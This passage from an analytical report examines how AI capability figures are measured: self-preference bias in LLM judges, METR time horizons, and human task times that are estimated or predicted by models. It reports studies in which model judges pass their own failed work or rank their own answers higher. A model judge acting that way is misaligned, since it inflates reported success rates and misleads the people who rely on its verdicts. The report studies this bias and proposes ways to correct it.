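Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's answer with an equally wrong one. For each question *x* that a judge *J* had got wrong, they measured how likely *J* was to choose its own answer over a better one from a reference model *R*. They then substituted an answer from a third model *K* that had also lost to the reference, and measured again. The difference is

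Δs(*x*) = s(*x*, *J*'s answer, *R*'s answer) − s(*x*, *K*'s answer, *R*'s answer),

where s is the probability that *J* votes for the first answer in the brackets. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

*T* = mean of Δs ÷ √(variance of Δs ÷ *N*),

where *N* is the number of questions. If *J* has no special preference for its own wrong answers, the average difference should be zero or less. A large positive *T* is evidence of self-preference.

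Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the judges' general difficulty with these questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, which leaves 10.4%. About half of the results remained statistically significant. The average conceals large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Chance of choosing another model's worse answer | Difference |
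|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

The last row comes from a rerun of the 2024 summary experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse. GPT-4 chose its own poor summaries less often than other models' poor summaries, so the original finding did not hold. But for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models, between 31% and 40% of the measured self-preference remained on maths, code and exam questions. All the judges are now old, and the pattern suggests that the problem could be larger in more capable ones.

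This result matters more for choosing how to correct a company's reported success rate than for estimating how large the error is. Suppose a solver completes 50 of 100 tasks and the judge wrongly passes 15 of the 50 failures, so the company reports 65%. If self-preference causes a tenth of those mistakes, switching to an equally capable judge from another developer would lower the reported rate only to about 63.5%, so using a more accurate judge would reduce the error much more than using a neutral one.

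### The same answer under different judges

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for quality by comparing only answers rated about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, from OpenAI and Google, scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point as equal. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, and a choice counted only if the judge made it again when the order of the answers was swapped. The baseline was how often the same judge consistently chose a given answer when both answers came from other models.

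| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Appel and colleagues at Anthropic used to judge Claude's conversations, was among the nine. If it judged its own work as harshly there, their 67% success rate on Claude.ai may be too low. But choosing between two good answers to a chat request is quite different from deciding whether one answer worked.

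The baseline also mainly corrects for how consistently a judge chooses, although Yang and colleagues intend it to cancel the judge's general taste in style. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers will still appear to favour itself, even if it would choose anybody's long answer. The pairs classed as equal in quality are only approximately equal. The two scoring models had a rank correlation of 0.66, and human experts agreed with the division into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time, on pairs picked to be difficult.

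To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among strongly biased models. A judge that has to choose the more accurate answer is less able to favour one for its familiar style.

Another way to handle quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used this method to measure family preference in four open-weight families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. No judge saw answers that it had written itself. The figures for two of the families show why the choice of comparison matters:

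| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for the other families | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Compared with the other three judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family a bonus of 7.6 points. The bonus was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7 across the four. It stayed about the same when the researchers controlled for quality using human ratings. The first two columns alone make the Qwen judge seem strongly biased (by 16 points) and the Yi judge seem fair, because they don't account for answer quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so part of the Qwen judge's preference was deserved, while the Yi judge overrated its family's weak answers.

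Awuni and colleagues also found a possible explanation. Language models assign a probability to each token given the text before it, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. As the researchers say, this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. But it suggests that a judge can favour related models without recognising which model wrote the text.

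*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in much newer models. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, and each model ranked all eight answers to every question with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favoured themselves, including those whose answers were among the weakest. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

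Comparing judges on the same answer rules out a simple quality difference, but it doesn't show which judge is right. A model that has worked out the correct treatment will rank its own answer higher than mistaken judges do. Such cases can't easily explain why all eight models favoured themselves, but a model can also favour its own answer because it holds a mistaken medical belief and makes the same mistake as writer and as judge.

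Judges don't always favour related models, however. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged customer complaint dialogues and each gave its largest bonus to its own family, though the effect was by far the weakest for GPT-5. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) compared models that generate text in two different ways. Two of the six judges gave lower scores to answers from models that generate text the same way they do. A company therefore can't assume that its judge is lenient towards related models, or correct the published rate by a standard amount.

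### Passing or failing one piece of work

Most of these experiments have the judge compare rival answers, but a success label is a verdict on a single piece of work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest match. Twelve models each judged whether pieces of work met the criteria in a rubric, one criterion at a time. For two of the benchmarks, a program could check the right answer. One had instructions such as "no commas", and the other had 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, where the judge had to decide whether the code would pass each test.

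Pombal and colleagues counted how often a judge wrongly passed failed work and calculated the ratio

share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is overall. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On the simpler instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two differed from 1 by a statistically significant amount.

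How much a ratio of 20 affects scores depends on how often GPT-5 passed other models' failures. That rate can be at most 5%, since GPT-5 can't pass more than 100% of its own failures. Suppose it passed 40% of its own failures and 2% of the others', and that GPT-5 and a rival each truly pass 80 of 100 tests. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5 would score 88% and the rival 80.4%. So the judge could be highly accurate overall and still add eight points to its own score.

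Part of the ratio may arise because stronger models fail only on harder problems, where mistakes are difficult to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But GPT-5 can still misjudge a program that most judges find easy. If it misreads a problem when writing the code, it may well misread it the same way when judging the code.

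A judge inflates a success rate whether it favours its own work or repeats its own misunderstanding, because it counts a failure as a success either way. A judge from another model family would help in both cases, since it would be less likely to share the misunderstanding. This is a stronger argument for an outside judge than the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues provide. However, Roytburg and colleagues used older judges and matched wrong answers question by question, which Pombal's ratio doesn't do.

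Self-preference can also affect scores when no program can check the answer. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by people, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges from different families. After allowing for general leniency, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5 and the small Gemma 4B by 10.9. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about following instructions. On the instructions that a program could check, a majority vote of several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

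*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction, from a task closer to agents' everyday work. It tests whether judges can assess how agents use software tools, with a program supplying the true score. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored its own work 0.012 too high on average. Its average error on four other models' work ranged from 0.024 too low to 0.034 too high, so it did not favour itself unusually. These averages can hide mistakes that cancel, such as passing some failures and failing some successes, whereas Pombal's ratio counts only the wrongly passed failures. Still, a company whose judge did this well on its own sessions could be fairly confident in the overall success rate.

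### Naming the author and hiding the author

Telling a model judge whose work it is scoring may be enough to change its scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this with material that contained no writing by any model. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Without author labels, the researchers found no overall self-preference after controlling for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

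The researchers then told the judges that each selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. On average, judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. The selection's true source had no detectable effect. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's, by 0.34.

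Author labels don't always increase self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the real names of the models, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. One possible reason is that a model may not recognise its own release name, whereas the label "your own" is unambiguous. Real names also carry reputations, which could raise or lower scores.

Companies can easily remove explicit labels by writing "the agent" in the prompt and replacing product names in the transcript. Anthropic's productivity study came close to this by referring to tasks done by "the Assistant", although a model trained to act as an assistant might still treat that as a reference to itself.

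Style is harder to hide. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer reading comprehension questions and explain their answers, then judge their own answers against other models'. They concentrated on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. In these cases, they had another model replace two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms. Human readers saw no difference in quality, but the judges became more likely to choose the correct answer:

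| Judge | Chose the correct answer, original wording | Chose the correct answer, two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The gains are small, and three of the four judges still did worse than guessing. The judges also still recognised their own work nearly as well as before. Kimi K2's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.9%, and GPT-OSS 20B's from 76.2% to 72.9%. Replacing two words with synonyms leaves the sentence structure, the order of the argument and most of the vocabulary unchanged.

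Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall, but it rose. With no difference in style left, the judges could still tell the answers apart by their content, and they chose the one they agreed with. This is the same problem as a judge repeating its own misunderstanding, and rewording the answers cannot remove it.

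Restyling code also helped sometimes. When another model rewrote the code in a different style with the same behaviour, Llama 3.3 70B, judging against GPT-4o as the rival, improved its accuracy on cases it had got wrong from 39% to 50%. Llama 3.1 70B, judging against the same rival, didn't improve.

An agent's transcript probably reveals its author more clearly than a short answer does, because it may contain hundreds of messages and shows the agent's habits, such as the order in which it opens files, how it words comments and which tests it runs. Rewriting the transcript to hide these habits would take a lot of work and could remove evidence the judge needs. A company could instead have the judge grade the finished code and test results without the agent's account of them. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) similarly proposes that judges grade records from external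 systems and not the agent's own description of what it did.

### The effect on success labels

The evidence on self-preference applies fairly directly to success labels, because a judge that reads a session and marks it as a success does much the same task as Pombal's judges. The main difference is that a session can contain evidence from outside the solver, such as a user's complaint or a failed test, which should reduce self-preference. Anthropic's four-class standard leaves more to the judge's discretion than its later standard, which requires tests, commits or confirmation by the user.

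Self-preference would inflate the success rate most for the hardest tasks, because these have the most failures for a judge to pass by mistake. If the judge wrongly passes a share *f* of failures and never rejects a success, then

reported rate = true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

If a solver truly succeeds on 80% of routine tasks and 20% of open-ended ones, a judge that passes a tenth of failures would report rates of 82% and 28%. The routine rate rises by two points and the open-ended rate by eight, so the gap between the solver's performance on easy and hard tasks also looks smaller than it is.

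A judge that wrongly passes a constant share of failures overstates each success rate but understates the rise between them. If the true open-ended rate doubled from 20% to 40%, a judge that passed 10% of failures would report 28% and then 46%, a rise of 18 points instead of 20. Self-preference is therefore a bigger threat to Anthropic's figure of 76% than to the 50-point rise behind it. If Claude as the judge passed a fifth of the failures, the true rate would be 70%, and if it passed two fifths, 60%. For self-preference to explain the whole rise from 26% to 76%, Claude would have had to go from passing no failures to passing about 68% of them within six months.

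A smaller change in bias is quite possible, particularly if a company upgrades the judge along with the solver. An older judge might be good at spotting a new solver's mistakes because it doesn't make the same ones, or bad at it because it can't follow the work. Running the old and new judges on the same sessions would show the difference, as it would for a new difficulty labeller.

Anthropic checked its judge by having Claude choose between a model's next step and a person's. It could add a baseline like the one Roytburg and colleagues used, with poor suggestions from another developer's model that match the quality of Claude's own poor suggestions. If Claude accepted both equally often, the problem would be its accuracy, and a judge from another model family would be unlikely to fix it.

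### The possible effects on difficulty labels

These experiments are only indirect evidence about difficulty labels, because labelling a task's difficulty doesn't involve comparing rival answers. A labeller that reads only the request has no work of its own to favour. If it reads the whole session, its opinion of the solution could influence how difficult it rates the task. No experiment seems to have tested whether a model rates tasks differently when it solved them itself, and there are plausible reasons to expect either higher or lower ratings.

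The labeller might overestimate the difficulty of tasks it solved. If it rates its work as more thorough or ingenious than other judges do, it may also rate the task as more demanding. The effect would be strongest when the labeller has to estimate how long a person would need to produce the same output, because a judge that overvalues the output would also overestimate the hours. This would make the solver look more capable, as the upgrading labeller did in the example of 1,000 tasks.

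Chae and colleagues found a small effect in this direction. They repeated their labelling experiment with 90 research proposals written by models. When the prompt described a proposal as the judge's own, the scores for novelty and excitement rose, but the score for feasibility fell by 0.12 on a ten-point scale. A less feasible project is roughly a harder one. The same proportional shift on Anthropic's five-point complexity scale would be about 0.05, compared with the reported rise of 0.6. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so we can't infer from this result how a judge would rate a task it had already completed.

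The labeller might instead rate tasks it solved as too easy. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family is more predictable to it. If a labeller takes a predictable solution as a sign of an easy task, it will underestimate the difficulty of tasks that it or a related model solved, though a person reading the same session might find the crucial step surprising. The low ratings would make the solver look worse on open-ended tasks, as the downgrading labeller did in that example.

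Neither tendency would necessarily depend on whether the model solved the task. A model's failed attempts are also its own work and may be just as predictable to it, so the labels could shift for solved and failed tasks alike. The errors could depend on the outcome if one model labels both success and difficulty in a single pass, because a failure it mistakes for a success would then also get the difficulty label it gives to solved tasks.

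Researchers could measure the effect of authorship by having agents from two developers attempt the same tasks, then having a labeller from each developer estimate the human time from every transcript. If the Claude labeller's estimates were 20% higher than the OpenAI labeller's for both agents' transcripts, the Claude labeller would be giving longer estimates in general. If they were 20% higher for Claude's transcripts and the same for OpenAI's, authorship would be affecting the labels, and adding labellers from other developers would help show which labeller was responsible. Comparing solved and failed attempts separately would show whether the effect changes the success rate in each class or mostly moves tasks between classes whether or not the agent solved them.

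## Time horizons: task length measured, inferred or guessed

For most of its tasks, METR measures task length by timing people and uses a program to check whether the model solved the task, so neither label comes from a model. Timing people is expensive, so other researchers have tried to estimate human hours instead. Some infer them from which tasks models fail, and others have models predict them. METR also relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks.

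### Timing people separately from the model

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. The researchers collected 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, ranging from identifying which file probably contains a password to eight-hour research projects. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so successful attempts of 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour.

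A model then attempts each task about eight times. For each model, METR fits the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly 50%, so *h* is the time horizon.

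With natural logarithms and β = 1, the odds of success are *h* ÷ *t*. A model that solves 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has odds of 4, 1 and ¼, which exactly fit a horizon of 60 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). Over those years the horizon doubled about every seven months.

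Timing people separately avoids the circularity because nothing the model does can change a task's measured length. If a new model solves a four-hour task with three commands, the task still counts as four hours, and the success raises the model's horizon. METR also calculates each model's horizon individually, so one model's results can't change another model's horizon.

How long a task takes still depends on whom METR times. On a few repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. But this is a question of definition, which METR can answer by stating whom it timed.

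The curve is less reliable away from the 50% point. METR (2026) warns that better performance on tasks a model rarely solves can lower its 80% horizon. Suppose that, in the example above, the next model does equally well on the short and medium tasks but solves 40% of the four-hour ones. With equal numbers of tasks at each length, the 50% horizon rises to about 97 minutes. But the curve also flattens, so the 80% horizon falls from 15 minutes to about 11, even though the model does no worse at any task length.

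### Estimates for the longest tasks

METR had no usable human timings for 21 of the original tasks, so it estimated their length from evidence such as staff test runs and the times for similar tasks. A much larger share of the long tasks have estimated lengths. The January 2026 version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and five of them have measured human times, down from six.

The best models' time horizons now depend on very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks.

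Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs and changes to open-source software. People had sorted these tasks into time bands without doing them, and the results showed that such guesses can badly distort a trend.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
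| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues think SWE-bench's guessed task times probably explain part of the difference. They had assigned 3.9 minutes to tasks in the "under 15 minutes" band, but contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of them. Two tasks in the band of one to four hours took between two and three hours, close to the assigned two hours. The guesses were therefore far too low for easy tasks and about right for longer ones, which is the reverse of compression and makes progress look too fast. However, the check covered only six tasks, and the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work.

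METR extended its suite again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers difficulty estimation and baselining (timing people) in the same appendix, so the new difficulty figures presumably combine estimates with measured times. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Estimates are hard to avoid at that length, since timing even one person on a month-long task takes a month of skilled work.

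The update also includes open-ended tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Having staff judge success is slow, but it avoids a model judge's bias toward its own output.

### How much errors in human time matter

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to test how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. METR's calculation treats each task's time as exact, even if it comes from one or two attempts or from an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

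The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's January estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8 hours.

METR counts only successful human attempts, which makes the time horizons too short. On long tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and the people who succeeded were probably faster than average. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had practical reasons to leave the failures out. Its payments encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to tasks they could finish, so many failures are weak evidence of how hard the task was.

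METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that might change the doubling time. Suppose the horizon appears to grow from 30 minutes to eight hours in 16 months, doubling four times, or once every four months. If the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the eight-hour tasks would have taken the slower group 16 hours. By that group's times, the horizon would have doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months.

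The choice of tasks has had a larger effect than any of ErnestScribbler's variations. With the January 2026 suite, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Statistical choices matter too. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

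Equal growth in the horizon doesn't always mean equal growth in ability, even with perfect timings. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve instead. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

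The past trend also doesn't determine how time horizons will grow. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the January data about equally well, but the curves diverge sharply after that.

Similar trends on other benchmarks give only limited support. A critic writing on Transformer, an AI news site, points out that many of the horizons for other subjects also rely on annotators' guesses of task length, and that developers train their models intensively for all of these benchmarks. The trends could therefore agree because they share errors.

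### Human time inferred from models' failures

*BRIDGE*, the study of human completion times whose researchers also had two commercial models guess them, starts from the results of many models on many tasks. Its method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. The probability that model *j* solves task *i* is

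σ(*a*ᵢ × (θⱼ − *b*ᵢ)),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. METR's formula looks much the same, but METR fixes each task's difficulty at the logarithm of its human time. *BRIDGE* estimates difficulty from the models' successes and failures.

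The resulting scale has no units, so the researchers used METR's tasks to convert it into time:

log(human time) = slope × *b* + intercept.

This line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's human times. Each unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26, so a task two units harder than a one-hour task would take a person about five hours. With this conversion, researchers can estimate the human time for any task that enough models have attempted, without timing anyone or reading the task.

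The estimates in *BRIDGE* were more accurate than the guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in both comparisons with human data. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the *BRIDGE* estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. The two models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their guesses were too close together to separate the longer time bands well, and *BRIDGE* matched the bands much better.

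These comparisons are weaker than they look. The Cybench times are those of the first person or team to solve each challenge in a competition, while METR's scale describes a typical contractor. An accurate estimate for a typical person should therefore be longer than the Cybench time, so the two models may have overestimated less than the comparison suggests. *BRIDGE* explained only 45% of the variation in the Cybench times. The SWE-bench bands are guesses too, and on tasks in the shortest band, METR's contractors usually took longer than the band allowed.

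Fithian's flat stretch is another problem for *BRIDGE*, which infers a task's length from its difficulty. If models find 2-minute and 30-minute tasks about equally hard, their results don't distinguish the two. *BRIDGE* estimates that the typical SWE-bench Verified task takes roughly 4 to 15 minutes, in the middle of that range.

### When "hard" means that models fail

*BRIDGE* is circular because it assigns a task a long human time when models fail at it. This usually works, since most tasks that models fail also take people longer. But in METR's suite, two of the tasks on which models did worst relative to human completion time involved guessing a hidden function when information about it was costly. *BRIDGE* would tend to overestimate the human time for such tasks, and would underestimate it for long, repetitive coding that models do easily.

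Rebuilding the difficulty scale around a new model can hide progress. Suppose a model solves 20% of a group of equally difficult tasks and its successor solves 80%. With a discrimination of 1, the successor's ability is about 2.8 units higher, and its horizon is nearly ten times as long. If researchers then dropped the old model and rebuilt the scale around the new one, the tasks would be rated 2.8 units easier instead. An eight-hour task would then count as about 50 minutes, although a person would still need eight hours.

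*BRIDGE* avoids this extreme by keeping older models' results and METR's timed tasks in the same calculation. Its difficulty estimates are also stable when results are missing. After the researchers removed half of the results at random, the new estimates had a rank correlation above 0.97 with the originals. But removing results at random doesn't test what happens when developers train models for one benchmark. The models would then solve more of its tasks, *BRIDGE* would shorten the inferred human times, and part of the models' gain would be recorded as lower task difficulty.

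If every model fails a task, the results can't show how far beyond them it is, so *BRIDGE* leaves out the Cybench tasks that no model solved. This is sensible, but human completion times for those tasks would be the most useful for measuring the next generation of models.

Errors in the success labels can also distort estimates of human time. *BRIDGE* includes GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the models being judged, graded the results without seeing any expert's answer. *BRIDGE* estimates that the typical GDPval task takes roughly 4 to 15 minutes, which seems very short for tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their real work. A lenient judge could explain this, because accepting poor work makes tasks look easier and so shortens their estimated times.

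The growth rate from *BRIDGE*, a doubling about every six months, is close to METR's original estimate of seven months. The researchers call this independent validation, but they used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours and included METR's model results in the fit. The agreement mainly shows that the trend still appears after adding other benchmarks and many more models.

An estimate of growth can also depend on which models it includes. For example, capability might appear to be growing twice as fast as before in an index built from one developer's models, but only one and a half times as fast as before in an index that includes every developer's models.

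If the researchers added the other developers' models only to the trend, the gap would mean that the first developer had sped up more than the industry as a whole. But if the added models' results also helped to set the difficulty scale, the scale itself could have changed. In a two-parameter model like the one in *BRIDGE*, solving a task adds more to a model's estimated ability when the task has high discrimination. If the first developer's newest models solve a group of tasks that equally strong rivals still fail, then among that developer's models alone, these tasks separate old from new very well. With the rivals included, the tasks track general ability less closely, so they get a lower discrimination and the developer's gains on them count for less. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, because gains on tasks that only one developer's models can do may be what speeds up its research.

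Outsiders can't easily examine the choices behind one prominent estimate of this kind. According to Newsroom America, METR reported in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are significantly uncertain about it.

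### Human hours predicted by models

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks, such as recognising a star or a pentagon in a cloud of points. Its creator couldn't afford to time people, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* had four models predict how long a typical AI researcher would need, without AI, to reach each of five scores on each task. It then fitted a curve like METR's. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4, released in June 2023, to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

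The four models' predictions for the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator guessed the times for three tasks before seeing the predictions. These guesses were about a third as long as the models' predictions for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. But they are also guesses, and the creator knows the tasks well, so they don't show whose estimates were right.

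The labels also depend partly on what models had achieved. The prompt included programs that models had written for the task, with their scores, and noted any range of scores that had no example. A labeller given no example above 90% may rate 90% as very hard to reach and predict a longer time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both labellers and solvers. But the predicted times were the same for every solver, whereas labels might shift when a company labels each quarter's work afresh.

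METR's estimates for similar models are much lower:

| Model | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | METR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 hours | 3.6 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 hours | about 12 hours | 3 |

The GPT-4 versions differ slightly, the tasks are different, and the confidence intervals are wide. Still, the table shows that two scales can give horizons that differ severalfold for every model while both placing the three models far apart. WeirdML's horizon doubles every 4.8 months, which is between METR's long-run and more recent doubling times.

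A labelling error that multiplies every predicted time by the same factor would leave that doubling time unchanged. If every predicted time is three times too long, so is every horizon, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. The trend does change if the factor varies with task length. If the labeller turns a true time *t* into *c* × *t*^*k*, the measured doubling time is the true one divided by *k*, whatever the value of *c*. For example, if the labeller turns every fourfold difference into a twofold one, *k* is ½, and a horizon that doubles every four months appears to double every eight.

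The predictions exceed the creator's guesses by more at higher scores, which suggests that the scale is stretched. After recalibrating all the predictions to match these guesses, the creator found a doubling time of 5.7 months. Over the 32 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, a doubling time of 4.8 months gives about 100-fold growth, while one of 5.7 months gives about 49-fold. Progress is very fast in both cases, so an error of this size doesn't change that conclusion.

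If the error is constant, the order of the models and any change in the growth rate are also still correct, but the number of hours is wrong, which matters for both Claude.ai's 19-hour figure and OpenAI's time bands.

Forecasts are less sensitive to an error in the starting horizon than to an error in the doubling time. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculated that models would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be another 4.8 years later.

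A fixed threshold is much more sensitive to the estimated task times. Many AI developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities. If one of them set the trigger at a horizon of 40 hours, the predicted times in WeirdML would put Claude Opus 4.6 just below it. Dividing those times by three to eight, in line with the WeirdML creator's guesses, would put the model at 5 to 13 hours.

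## Rubrics written by people

Timing people on a task establishes how long it is, but someone still has to decide whether the finished work is good enough. No program can do that for a research paper or the design of a chart. In three evaluations from 2026, people set the standard in a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks the work against. Epoch AI's Automation Reports use the standard that Epoch applies to its own employees. A team led by researchers at Princeton University had scientists review papers that AI agents wrote on the scientists' own unpublished questions. Cognition's programming benchmark FrontierCode uses criteria from maintainers, the people who run open-source projects and decide which changes to merge into the code.

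### Meeting two thirds of the criteria

Epoch AI chose 11 tasks from work its staff do regularly. They cover graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get, then made one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

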